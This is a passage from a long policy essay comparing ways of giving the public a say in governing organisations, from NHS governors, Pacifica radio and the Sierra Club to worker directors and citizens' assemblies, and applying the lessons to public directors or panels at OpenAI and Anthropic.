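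In October the health secretary, Yvette Cooper, dropped a related plan to abolish Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, after criticism from several parties, according to a Guardian report cited in UA.News' *Міністерка Купер зберегла Healthwatch England*. This addresses the fear that patients would lose both Healthwatch and governors at once. The report does not mention any change to the plan for governors. NHS Providers expects the law to take effect by 1 April 2027, and until then trusts must keep holding elections for governor posts that are due to be abolished.

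If the Bill passes, England will have replaced indirect election of hospital directors with government appointment and local consultation. The complaints on record are about indifference, narrow interests and lack of influence. Voters electing celebrities or extremists did not prompt the change, and the government's list of complaints does not include governors choosing bad directors.

### The Pacifica radio stations

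Hospital governors had powers they seldom used. At Pacifica, an American radio network, elected representatives have used theirs constantly, often against one another.

The pacifist Lewis Hill founded the Pacifica Foundation in 1946 to run radio stations funded by listeners' donations instead of advertising. It owns five, in Berkeley, Los Angeles, New York, Houston and Washington. Until 1999 the stations' local advisory boards helped choose the national board. That year the national board began choosing its own members. Listeners already suspected that it wanted to make the stations more conventional or even sell one. In July 1999 managers locked the staff out of KPFA, the Berkeley station, and thousands of people marched in protest.

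Listeners, local board members and dissident directors sued. A settlement in December 2001 replaced the national board with an interim one, which wrote new bylaws. The first elections under those bylaws began in 2003. Anyone who gives $25 or volunteers for three hours in a year can vote. Listeners at each station elect 18 members of a 24-seat local station board, and staff elect the other six. Each local board sends four of its members to the national board, which has 22 directors, including two from affiliated stations. Voters rank the candidates, as at Wikimedia.

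The bylaws came out of a revolt against a self-perpetuating board. They made it very difficult for any small group to seize the network again, but they also made the network difficult to run. Elections take place in two years out of every three, and critics within the network say each one costs $200,000 or more, a serious sum for an organisation that struggles to pay its bills. An election counts only if 10% of listener members vote, and some stations have had to keep the polls open longer to reach that threshold.

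Organised slates formed early and lasted. At KPFA they fought for years over whether paid staff or volunteers should fill the most popular hours. In March 2014 a majority on the national board dismissed the executive director, Summer Reese. She refused to accept the decision and, with her supporters, occupied the Berkeley headquarters for about two months, until a court sided with the majority. In October 2019 an interim director shut down local programming at WBAI, the New York station, and dismissed most of its staff. Other directors disowned him, and local programming returned within weeks. In both disputes, directors from the same board went to court against each other.

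Pacifica was short of money throughout this period. In 2017 the owner of the Empire State Building won a judgment of about $1.8 million for unpaid rent on the transmitter of Pacifica's station WBAI, and the next year Pacifica borrowed more than $3 million to settle its debts. It had also lost its federal broadcasting grants after failing to produce audited accounts on time.

It would be unfair to blame elections for all of that. WBAI had signed an expensive lease, podcasts drew listeners away from every kind of radio, and KPFA has done better than WBAI under the same bylaws. But late accounts are a failure of management, and a chief executive who expects a new board majority every year or so has little reason to start projects that take years. Few directors had much experience running a business with a multimillion-dollar budget, and the rules did not require it.

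Reformers have tried to shrink the national board and hold fewer elections. In 2020 members voted by a wide margin against replacing the bylaws. A second attempt in 2021 won a narrow majority among listeners but lost among staff, so the old system remained. People who had won seats under the existing rules campaigned on both sides. Members evidently did not see the elections as the problem, or at least trusted the reformers less than the existing board.

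### The Sierra Club in 2004

Critics of elections most fear that an organised group will sign up supporters as members of a charity, win a low-turnout vote and redirect the charity. The best-known American attempt to do this was at the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation that then had about 750,000 members. Its members directly elect its 15 directors, five each year.

Some Sierra Club members had long wanted the club to campaign for lower immigration, arguing that population growth harms the environment. They lost a ballot on the issue in 1998 by about 60% to 40%. In 2004 they backed three candidates for the board, including Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado. Sympathetic directors already held several seats, and one of them, Paul Watson of the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, had said publicly that they were close to a majority. Groups opposed to immigration urged their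 supporters to join the club and vote.

The club's leadership opposed the slate. Thirteen former presidents warned members against it, and the club sent a notice with the ballot about outside groups trying to influence the result. Morris Dees, co-founder of the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, ran so that he could use his candidate's statement to warn members, and asked people not to vote for him.

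About 171,000 members voted, nearly 23% of the membership and more than twice the usual turnout. The candidates backed by the nominating committee won all five seats by wide margins. A year later, members rejected a change in immigration policy by roughly five to one.

This is encouraging evidence about the risk of capture. Members who ignored the election in ordinary years voted when something was at stake, and a slate that might have won at 9% turnout could not win at 23%. The slate's defeat also depended on the leadership noticing in time, well-funded allies and weeks of national press coverage.

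The losing side thought the leadership had cheated. They sued over the board's use of club money and publications to influence the contest, and lost in the California courts. Their complaint still had some merit. The election notice was accurate about outside involvement, but the directors who approved it were also defending their own majority, and their opponents could not put a reply in the same envelope. Letting a board warn voters about a hostile takeover also lets it describe ordinary opposition as one.

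### The National Trust and the Quick Vote

Britain's National Trust, which looks after historic houses and countryside, has more than five million members. They elect half of its 36-person council, outside organisations appoint the other half, and the council appoints the board of trustees.

In September 2020 the National Trust published a report on the links between its properties and colonialism and slavery. Critics who thought the charity was abandoning its purpose for politics founded Restore Trust in 2021, and since then the group has recommended candidates for the council and proposed resolutions at annual meetings. The National Trust says its work on history is part of looking after the houses properly. Both sides claim to be defending the charity's mission, so judging which of them would lead it away from that mission requires first deciding who is right about what the mission is.

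In 2022 the National Trust introduced the Quick Vote, a single box that members can tick to support every candidate recommended by the council's nominations committee and follow the trustees' advice on every resolution. Members can still vote for each seat separately. Restore Trust's candidates all lost in 2022 and 2023, among them Jonathan Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge. The group's resolution to abolish the Quick Vote also failed in 2023.

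The charity defends the box by saying that building societies and other large membership bodies use the same device and that it makes voting easier for people with little time. Easier voting has some value when only about 2% or 3% of members vote. But the box made it easier to vote only for the recommended candidates. Members who wanted to back the challengers had to find their names in a long list, and the people who gained from the default were colleagues of the people who designed it. No one can tell how many members would have chosen the recommended candidates without the box. A fairer ballot would provide a box for every slate with enough support, or for none.

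Restore Trust could not have taken control quickly even without the Quick Vote. Winning every elected seat over three years would have given it half of the council, and members' resolutions do not bind the trustees.

### What indirect election fixed

Indirect election is meant to give the public a say without asking millions of people to judge a finance director's qualifications. It worked in that narrow respect at the hospitals. Voters only had to choose governors they trusted to recruit non-executive directors, and the governors chose from outside applicants with the help of interviews and advice. The directors never had to campaign, and their legal duties did not conflict with promises to voters.

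Pacifica also has an intermediate layer, but it got none of these benefits because its local boards send their own members to the national board, whereas a hospital governor cannot sit on the hospital's board. Pacifica's directors are therefore chosen by themselves and the allies they ran with, so the same slates and quarrels carry over to the national board.

The extra layer did not raise turnout and may have lowered it, because people were voting for someone whose only important power was to choose someone else. It also did not give the voters' representatives independent information, and it weakened voters' control over the people in charge. A hospital member angry about a closure could vote against a governor who had no part in the decision, then hope that enough new governors would refuse to reappoint the chair two or three years later.

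The bodies that control OpenAI and Anthropic already form an intermediate layer. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, so electing some of them would resemble the hospital design. But an organised group would need only three of the five trustee seats for a majority, compared with a dozen or so seats at a hospital. If the public elected the OpenAI Foundation's directors and its board still overlapped with the company's, the winners would go straight onto the company's board, as they do at Pacifica.

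## Would a few public directors change what a board decides?

Hospital governors and Wikimedia's editors had a say in filling at least half the seats on their boards. An AI company that agreed to public directors would more likely offer one seat, or perhaps three, and the other directors could outvote the public ones whenever they agreed with each other. The value of such a seat depends on how often one vote decides the outcome and on what a director can do without winning votes.

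### How often one vote decides

On a board of 11 with one public director, the public vote decides a motion only if the other ten split five to five. Otherwise the result is the same whichever way the public director votes. If each of the ten backs management with probability p, and none of them influences another, the chance of an even split is:

P = C(10, 5) × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁵

A single public director's vote decides the outcome when the other ten directors split five to five, which can happen in C(10, 5) = 252 ways. If each of the ten votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of that split is 252 in 1,024, or 24.6%. If each backs management nine times out of ten, it falls to 0.15%. At 50 votes a year, the public director's vote would then decide the outcome about once every 13 years on average.

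Adding three public directors to the same ten would make a board of 13, where seven votes carry a motion. If the three always voted together, they would decide the result whenever four, five or six of the others backed management. That would happen 65.6% of the time if each of the others were equally likely to vote either way, and 1.3% of the time if each backed management nine times out of ten.

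| Body | Public seats | Chance of deciding, others evenly inclined | Chance of deciding, others back management 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five trustees, as at Anthropic's trust | 1 | 37.5% | 4.9% |
| Seven directors, as on Anthropic's board | 1 | 31.3% | 1.5% |
| 11 directors | 1 | 24.6% | 0.15% |
| 13 directors | 3 | 65.6% | 1.3% |

*What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) covers more ordinary business, using the minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5% of the issues they discussed, and on 99% of issues they were given only one option.

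Real directors do not vote independently, though, and this can raise or lower the chance that a public director's vote decides the outcome. Suppose all ten of the others back management on four decisions out of five, and on the fifth each is equally likely to go either way. Each still backs management 90% of the time overall, but the chance that the public director's vote decides rises from 0.15% to 4.9%, because all the disagreement falls on the same decisions. If the ten always follow the chair instead, they never split, so the public director's vote never decides anything.

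In early October 2026, Anthropic's board was close to the favourable case for a public director's influence, because the trust and the stockholders had three directors each. A public director in the empty seventh seat would have had the deciding vote whenever the two groups opposed each other, though outsiders do not know whether they ever did.

The formula also leaves out everything a director does besides voting. Directors can see internal documents, ask for an item to go on the agenda, and question an executive in front of colleagues. Managers may drop a plan before it reaches a vote rather than defend it. Directors can also have their dissent written into the minutes, where an attorney general or a court might later read it. In the Israeli minutes, boards asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues, about three times as often as they disagreed with the chief executive.

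### Directors chosen by the government

A majority can weaken these powers by making decisions in a committee that excludes the public director. Nicholas Biddle did this while running the Second Bank of the United States, a private bank with a federal charter. The U.S. president appointed five of its 25 directors, and in 1833 government directors told President Andrew Jackson that Biddle had kept them off the committee that handled the bank's most important lending. They could not outvote Biddle, but their report helped Jackson justify moving the government's deposits to other banks.

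The U.S. Congress tried to prevent that kind of exclusion at the Union Pacific, the railway company that built part of the first line across the country. A July 1864 act gave the government five directors, exempted them from the rule that directors must own shares, and put at least one of them on every committee. Meanwhile, the company's insiders enriched themselves through Crédit Mobilier, a construction firm they controlled, which charged the railway far more than the work cost. The government directors did not stop them. One of those directors, the New York congressman James Brooks, had Crédit Mobilier shares put in his son-in-law's name, and the House of Representatives censured him in 1873.

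In 1962 Congress created Comsat, the Communications Satellite Corporation, to run satellite links. *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, from Japan's space agency, JAXA, describes a company "for profit which will not be an agency" of the government. The president appointed three of its 15 directors with the Senate's consent, and Congress kept this arrangement when it revised the board in 1969, according to JAXA. Lee Loevinger, then the Justice Department's head of antitrust, recalled in COMSAT History's interview *Lee Loevinger* that he had suggested, as a compromise, letting the president appoint some but not all of the directors. He thought this did much to break a deadlock in the Senate.

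President Lyndon Johnson's first choices were the chairman of General Motors, the head of the country's main union federation and the president of the University of California, all of whom already had demanding jobs. The law professor Herman Schwartz examined the arrangement in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1965, and later writers usually cite his article for its doubts about government directors. He wrote about a year after the three took their seats, so he could analyse the legal design but had little evidence of how the directors behaved.

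Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that Congress set up and later turned over to private stockholders, had more presidential directors. Its charter let the president appoint five of its 18 directors every year. Shays quoted that provision in *Amendment to H.R. 1427*, which proposed abolishing the seats. Presidential appointees were on the board while the company misstated its profits by billions of dollars. Neither they nor the 13 directors elected by stockholders caught the problem, which the company's regulator exposed in 2004. Congress removed the presidential seats in 2008.

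That September the government took control of the whole company. Under Fannie Mae's code of conduct, its directors now serve on behalf of the federal regulator and owe duties only to it. In March 2025, three days after Bill Pulte took office as its head, the regulator removed eight of Fannie Mae's directors and six at its competitor Freddie Mac. Pulte became chair of both boards, according to The Real Deal's *FHFA Director Overhauls Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac Boards* (2025). A government that can replace a whole board does not need to persuade its members, but the public's influence then depends on one official.

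Charles Elson, who studies corporate governance at the University of Delaware, thinks government seats are bad for the other directors and for investors. Elson (2017) describes the appointee's position as "precarious". The appointing official expects the appointee to support government policy, but the appointee has a legal duty of loyalty to the company.

Adding outsiders may achieve little even without a government sponsor. In *Restructuring the Corporate Board of Directors*, Solomon (1978) studied Mattel, Northrop and Lockheed, which courts had ordered to add outside directors and new committees. He concluded that making managers accountable was too complex for board reform to solve. Three companies that had recently had scandals are a small and unusual sample, but their boards changed much more than one public seat would change OpenAI's.

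### The golden share in US Steel

The US government's newest board seat came with a golden share, the device that *Shared Code* proposed for AI companies. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to the share in June 2025 to win approval for buying US Steel (Spotlight PA, 2025). According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), it lets the government appoint and remove one independent director and veto certain decisions, such as cuts in promised investment. Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026) reports that the vetoes also cover changing the company's name, moving its headquarters and idling plants. The share carries no financial stake.

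In November 2025, President Trump gave the seat to David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, and the veto powers to William Kimmitt, another Commerce official (Trump, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025). Unless the president decides otherwise, each keeps the role only while he works for the government. Shapiro is not independent of the president, though he may be independent of US Steel. The company had seven directors in July 2025 (AIST, *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors*, 2025), so if his seat was an addition, he has one vote in eight.

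Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reviewed the first year in June 2026. Asked whether the government had used the golden share or influenced the company indirectly, he said "a little bit", then indicated that it had not needed its formal powers, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He called the approach "noses in, fingers out" and said he settled matters in short phone calls with the chief executive, David Burritt. Burritt told Semafor that the arrangement had not changed the company's strategy.

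The two sides disagree about Granite City, an Illinois plant where the company had stopped steelmaking in 2023. Trump claimed to have blocked its closure. Burritt denied that the president had vetoed anything and said customer demand had brought a furnace back into use, though he conceded that US Steel would need approval to close a plant, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. Both men have an interest in their own version, and executives may change their plans because they expect a veto, even if no one uses it. Either way, the government's influence seems to come from its vetoes and telephone calls, which would exist without Shapiro's seat.

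### Clinics where patients hold the majority

At most of America's community health centres, patients have enough board seats to outvote the other members if they agree with one another. The country has about 1,400 of these organisations, which treat more than 30 million people in areas short of doctors. To receive their federal grants, most must have a board of nine to 25 members with a patient majority. No more than half of the other members may earn more than a tenth of their income from health care. The board hires and dismisses the centre's director, approves the budget, and decides services and opening hours.

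The public does not usually elect these boards. Federal rules leave the method of selection to each centre's bylaws, and sitting members commonly choose new members, so even a board with a public majority can choose its own successors. Under the rules, patient members should resemble the centre's patients in race, ethnicity and sex. Brad Wright, a health policy researcher who studied the boards in the early 2010s, found that patient members were often better off than the clinics' typical patients.

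The requirement has lasted since the 1970s, probably in large part because a centre that ignored it could lose its grants. By contrast, no public body pays most of OpenAI's or Anthropic's bills. Patients also learn relevant things by using a clinic, such as whether it answers the telephone and opens when people are off work, but using ChatGPT does not teach anyone whether the model could help to make a weapon.

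### Employees on German boards

German companies have two boards. An executive board runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board. In larger ones they elect half, but the shareholders' side has a tie-breaking vote.

It is hard to measure what those seats do, because companies with and without them differ in many other ways. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) avoids this problem by using a change in the law. Stock corporations of any size needed worker directors until August 1994, when a reform exempted new companies with 500 or fewer employees. Existing companies had to keep their worker directors. The paper compares companies founded just before the cutoff with those founded just after it and, as a check, makes the same comparison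 among limited liability companies, whose rules did not change.

Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. The estimates were close to zero and ruled out a rise of more than about 4%, whereas American studies typically find that union members earn 10% to 20% more than similar workers. Pay inequality within companies and labour's share of revenue did not change either.

The worst predictions about worker directors were also wrong. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that workers with power over a company would start "eating it up", which would drive away investors. But in a summary of the 2021 study, Jäger and colleagues report that long-term capital stocks were 40% to 50% larger in companies with worker directors. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), a review of this research, Jäger and Schoefer call capital intensity only "slightly" higher.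 The safe conclusion is that worker directors did not reduce investment.

Results from other countries are similar. In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Wages in those companies rose slightly compared with smaller companies, and productivity rose more. Jäger and Schoefer report similar results from France, where labour relations are more hostile, and found no significant effect of ten reforms across Europe on wages or growth. Employers do not seem to mind the seats much, since companies do not cluster just below the size at which the rules begin.

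Jäger and Schoefer suggest that the effects are small partly because worker directors are a minority and shareholders can outvote them. Many European employers also consult their staff informally, and unions and labour law already deal with many of the same problems. The Finnish system relies more on sharing information than on votes and produced the clearer gains in productivity.

These studies measured pay, investment and productivity, but supervisory boards do not set wages directly. A worker director might have stopped a bad merger without any of these measures showing it. The 1994 comparison also mostly covers companies with fewer than 500 employees, because larger ones had to have worker directors regardless of when they were founded.

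### Trustees of American public pensions

American public pension funds show larger effects, and harmful ones. Their trustees include state officials, officials' appointees, plan members, and members of the general public. In *Political Representation and Governance* (2016), Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh examined whether this mix affects how well the funds invest in private equity. They chose private equity because managers' results vary widely and each investment has a clear date, which let them link it to the trustees then in office. Their sample covered 210 funds and more than 13,000 investments between 1990 and 2011, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Why Politics Has No Place on Pension Boards*.

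They measured performance by the internal rate of return, roughly the yearly return after fees. The table gives the change for each additional tenth of the board, or one seat on a board of ten.

| Who holds the additional tenth of the seats | Change in yearly return, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Government officials whom another official appointed | −0.9 |
| Officials who sit on the board because of their office | −0.5 |
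| Plan members elected by other members | −0.2 to −0.4 |

Elected plan members and state officials had weaker results for different reasons. Elected members knew less about finance, which explained most or all of their weaker results. State officials knew a fair amount about finance, but boards with many of them put more money into real estate and into funds of funds, which charge an extra layer of fees. These boards also favoured managers from their own state and inexperienced managers with few other investors. Campaign donations from the finance industry to officials on the board were also associated with worse returns, but explained only part of the gap.

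The finding is a correlation, but poor returns probably did not lead states to choose more political boards, because laws had fixed the make-up of most boards decades before private equity mattered. The results also held when Andonov and colleagues compared funds within the same state.

The pension and German results do not necessarily conflict. A pension board picks investments, so a trustee's preferences can affect the returns, whereas a German worker director affects pay only indirectly. The pension estimates also describe whole boards, including some where officials were a majority, so they do not show the effect of a single official.

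### A public seat at OpenAI or Anthropic

The pension study suggests that how public directors are chosen matters at least as much as whether a board has them. Officials on pension boards steered money towards their own states. A director appointed by the US government could have a similar reason to favour American jobs or military contracts over people elsewhere, whom the mission is also meant to benefit. Elected trustees did less damage, and their main weakness was a lack of expertise, which training and paid advisers might partly remedy. But pension trustees can be judged by their fund's yearly return, while no comparable figure would measure whether releasing a model had benefited humanity, so a bad public director would be harder to spot.

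The German and Finnish findings are evidence against the fear that a few public directors would ruin a company. They are weaker evidence that public directors would make a company safer, because public directors would lack worker directors' inside knowledge of the business and union backing.

A public member's vote would also carry more weight among Anthropic's five trustees than on a larger board. At OpenAI, a public member of the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, would be close to the decisions that worry people most. Neither company has tried this, so these inferences rest on the voting arithmetic and the committee's powers. There is even less evidence about the Sanders bill, whose directors could fill half of a board.

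A director who loses a vote can still resign and say why. At a listed American company, if a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must disclose the disagreement and publish any letter the director has written about it. This rule now covers Anthropic but not OpenAI Group, which has not listed its shares. A public director at OpenAI Group would therefore need a written right to explain a resignation, with exceptions for genuine secrets.

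## Could citizens chosen by lot do the job instead of voters?

In most organisations that let the public elect board members, most eligible voters did not vote, and those who did often knew little about the candidates. Selection by lot involves far fewer people, each of whom does much more work. For an AI company, organisers might draw 100 people at random and pay them to spend several weekends studying the company and the candidates for its board, then choose between the candidates on everyone else's behalf.

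### How a draw works

Organisers usually call a body chosen this way a citizens' assembly. Six committees of Britain's House of Commons commissioned one on cutting carbon emissions, Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 and followed the usual steps:

1. The organisers posted invitations to 30,000 households picked at random. Fewer than 2,000 people offered to take part.
2. A computer drew 110 of those volunteers, so that the group matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity, education, place of residence and concern about climate change.
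3. Experts briefed the members over several weekends. Some gave background information, others argued for rival policies, and members could question all of them.
4. Members discussed the evidence in small groups, each with a facilitator who kept a few confident people from doing all the talking.
5. They voted by secret ballot, and the organisers published the totals in a report to Parliament.

### Why some people prefer it to an election

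The main attraction of choosing by lot is that nobody campaigns. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a manifesto from the nonprofit One Project, contrasts assemblies with "popularity-contest elections" and notes that their members "have no donors to please". An outside group cannot pack an assembly with recruits, as opponents of immigration tried to do at the Sierra Club, because only invited people can volunteer.

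Assembly members also have a better reason than voters to learn about the candidates. The charity members Brakman Reiser describes leave the reading to others because one vote among thousands rarely matters. A vote in an assembly of 100 might matter, and its members have whole days set aside for the work. They can ask a candidate follow-up questions, while a voter usually gets a short written statement.

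Ireland has the best-known successes. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended allowing abortion, and the following year about two-thirds of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. But in March 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of a later assembly, although the government had weakened that assembly's wording on care. After spending weekends on a subject, a group chosen to represent the public can hold very different views from the public.

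### How well a hundred people can stand in for millions

Assemblies of this kind have involved only tens or hundreds of people (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A panel of 100 is still a fair guide to what people broadly want, but a poor one to a close contest between two candidates. If 60% of the public holds a view and the draw is perfectly random, a majority of the panel will hold it about 97% of the time. If the public splits 52 to 48, the panel's majority will match the public's only about 62% of the time.

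Citizens chosen by lot are not a perfectly random sample, because most people who are invited decline. If 2% of a country belonged to an organised movement, and 30% of its members but only 3% of everyone else accepted an invitation, the movement would supply about 17% of the volunteers. Balancing the volunteers by age and region would do little to reduce that share. Balancing them by opinion, as the climate assembly did, would help, but someone has to decide which opinions to measure.

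The organisers also write the question, pick the experts and often draft the options, and these choices matter at least as much. Independent experts are harder to find on AI than on most subjects, because many of the people who can explain a safety evaluation work for a developer or used to. Letting opposing camps each choose some of the experts would help, provided that the company paying for the panel did not decide which groups counted as camps.

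The public also cannot vote the members out. Their service ends after a few weekends, and nobody can hold them responsible if the director they chose performs badly.

### What AI companies have asked the public

The AI companies' experiments were mostly surveys and online votes. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the set of principles Anthropic uses in training to shape how its Claude models behave. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own using Polis, a platform that sorts people into groups by how they vote and finds statements those different groups support. They cast more than 38,000 votes on over 1,100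 statements.

The researchers turned the popular statements into principles and trained an experimental model on them, then trained a second model on Anthropic's own principles for comparison. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well on language and reasoning tests. The two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half, and the public's put more weight on impartiality and accessibility.

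At least one of the public's ideas reached a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research. But in January 2026 it published a new 79-page constitution. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team drafted it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but none from the tens of millions of people who use Claude.

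The quality of the public's contribution is open to question too. The Odyssean Institute, a research group that promotes citizen deliberation, points to suggestions such as "AI should be more convenient" as a sign that participants got too little background. The participants had no expert briefing or discussion, the parts of an assembly that are supposed to improve people's judgment.

OpenAI began in 2023 by offering ten teams grants of $100,000 each to design a "democratic process" for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, and nearly 1,000 applied. In its call for proposals, OpenAI described the experiments as "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions". Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. It did lead to a new Collective Alignment team, whose job, OODA Loop reported, was to collect public input and build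 it into OpenAI's products.

The later work concerned the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI then surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, and *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the Spec and that OpenAI made changes where they did not. This is the clearest case of public input altering a leading company's rules, but OpenAI wrote the Spec, ran the survey and decided which disagreements to act on.

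Meta came closest to an assembly. In 2022 it and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions about bullying in virtual reality. Meta held two more Community Forums, in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people discussing AI chatbots, including how long the chatbots should keep users' data. Landemore admires these forums but names no policy that Meta changed because of them. Kris Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that it has since grown into a consortium of several companies. He says many early efforts across the field were "easily siloed away from core governance".

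None of these exercises could bind the company that ran it, and none of the companies asked participants who should sit on a board. OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission did not ask that question either.

### Information without authority

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the companies chose their questions deliberately. His newsletter post *There's a model for democratizing AI* describes the OpenAI grants as covering awkward matters that the company would rather not decide, such as when a chatbot should criticise a politician, and avoiding anything that touched its profits. A later essay, *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, names two of the missing questions, who decides on the release of new versions and who gets the money, and a board's directors have a large say over both.

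His deeper objection draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. A group that resembles the public can provide information about what the public thinks, as a map does about a country. But the resemblance does not authorise the group to act for anyone or make its members answerable to anyone. The people who convened the group can ignore its conclusions if they are inconvenient.

French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some, and his government watered down others. One Project wrongly calls the convention's recommendations binding. Farrell and Han, in *AI and Democratic Publics*, cite Macron's assemblies as an apparent failure of the whole approach. That criticism is only partly fair, because the members produced detailed proposals and the failure came afterwards.

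Farrell would rather see organised groups with power of their own. His example is the Hollywood actors' union, which went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI copies of its members. Farrell and Han also describe an American dispute over the formula for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and donor families had a lasting interest in the result, and they kept meeting until, after a decade, they reached a compromise that most could accept.

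This objection is persuasive about advisory panels but weaker against a panel with legal power. A jury resembles the community only roughly, and nobody can vote jurors out, yet its verdict counts because the law gives it force. If OpenAI's bylaws gave a panel the right to name a director, that panel would also have authority, though its members would not have to account for their choice. The present boards are no more accountable. The general public also could not copy the actors, who won by going on strike.

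In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes Anthropic in particular. He praises its 2026 constitution as the most sophisticated document of its kind, but argues that publishing a company's reasoning does not give the company democratic authority. He also complains that the document does not mention the 2023 experiment and includes none of its lessons. The document does omit the experiment, but the absence of its lessons is harder to prove. Anthropic could have absorbed a lesson without citing it, though nothing obliged it to.

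Abiri also notes that the constitution does not cover some specialised models, including ones for military use. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US Defense Department unrestricted use of Claude, citing its opposition to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and relied on its contract in the dispute. So even a public panel that had written the entire constitution would have had no say. A public director could at least have asked to see the contract, because a board's authority covers the whole company.

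However, Abiri would not consider a better-chosen Anthropic board enough. He wants public institutions to set the principles for every developer, and a seat on one company's board leaves that decision to the company.

### The proposals of 2026

In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for governing AI by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Newer proposals are more specific about who would be bound and how.

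Landemore's plan of August 2026 has three stages. First, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft global constitution within months. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions facilitated by AI systems. Finally, local and national assemblies would lead to a global assembly, which could replace the earlier text. Only this last stage clearly involves selection by lot. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.

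An obvious weakness of the first stage, which she admits, is that the companies would be summarising the public's views with their own models. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found models' apparent values more extreme than those of the average person surveyed in 88 countries. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a summary that leaned towards the models' own values.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), co-written by Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, compares the AI race between companies and countries to the stag hunt, a puzzle from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that the others will. In the same way, a developer or country that would gladly slow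 down keeps racing because it does not trust its rivals to slow down too.

On this view, the competitors in AI development need reassurance more than punishment. Evaluators working inside the companies could check whether each was keeping to an agreed pace. But the companies would hire those evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government would not be satisfied. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. It could have more credibility than any company's panel, but it would reassure no one unless Washington and Beijing each believed that members from the other country could speak freely.

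In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions from drafts submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies could refuse to take part, but only those offering models trained on one of the three constitutions could win federal contracts.

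Frazier's Council is the most practical of the proposals, because the government already sets conditions for what it buys. Its weak point is the briefing material, which experts in government and industry would compile and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably vet. Paul Christiano is both an adviser to the Center and a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which shows how small the pool of expertise is. The Council would also represent only Americans and would leave every board as it is.

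One Project's Global AI Assembly is the most ambitious proposal. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Citizens' assemblies would set goals and forbid certain risks, and a technical body would turn their decisions into standards. Governments could enforce the standards by controlling the supply of advanced chips, for example. The manifesto also proposes that the public own a governing share of large AI companies and exercise it through bodies independent of any administration. A governing share normally carries votes for directors, as it would under the Sanders bill, so these bodies could help choose company boards.

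One Project cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels that help set AI rules. Such panels therefore seem popular, but helping to set rules is a much smaller power than choosing a company's directors.

### Fifty Austrians and €25 million

Citizens chosen by lot have already decided how to use a charitable fortune. Marlene Engelhorn, a descendant of the founder of the chemical company BASF, inherited millions in Austria, which had abolished its inheritance tax in 2008. She thought it was wrong that she had paid no tax on the money, and in January 2024 she announced that other people would decide how to use €25 million of it.

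Engelhorn's team sent 10,000 invitations to randomly selected residents aged 16 or over. The organisers chose 50 of the volunteers to reflect the population in age, region, income and other traits. The group, the *Guter Rat* (Good Council), met in Salzburg over six weekends between March and June and heard from experts. Each member received €1,200 per weekend. Engelhorn had no veto. Members could not give Engelhorn's money to themselves, political parties or profit-making businesses, and if they had failed to reach a widely supported decision, it would have gone back to her.

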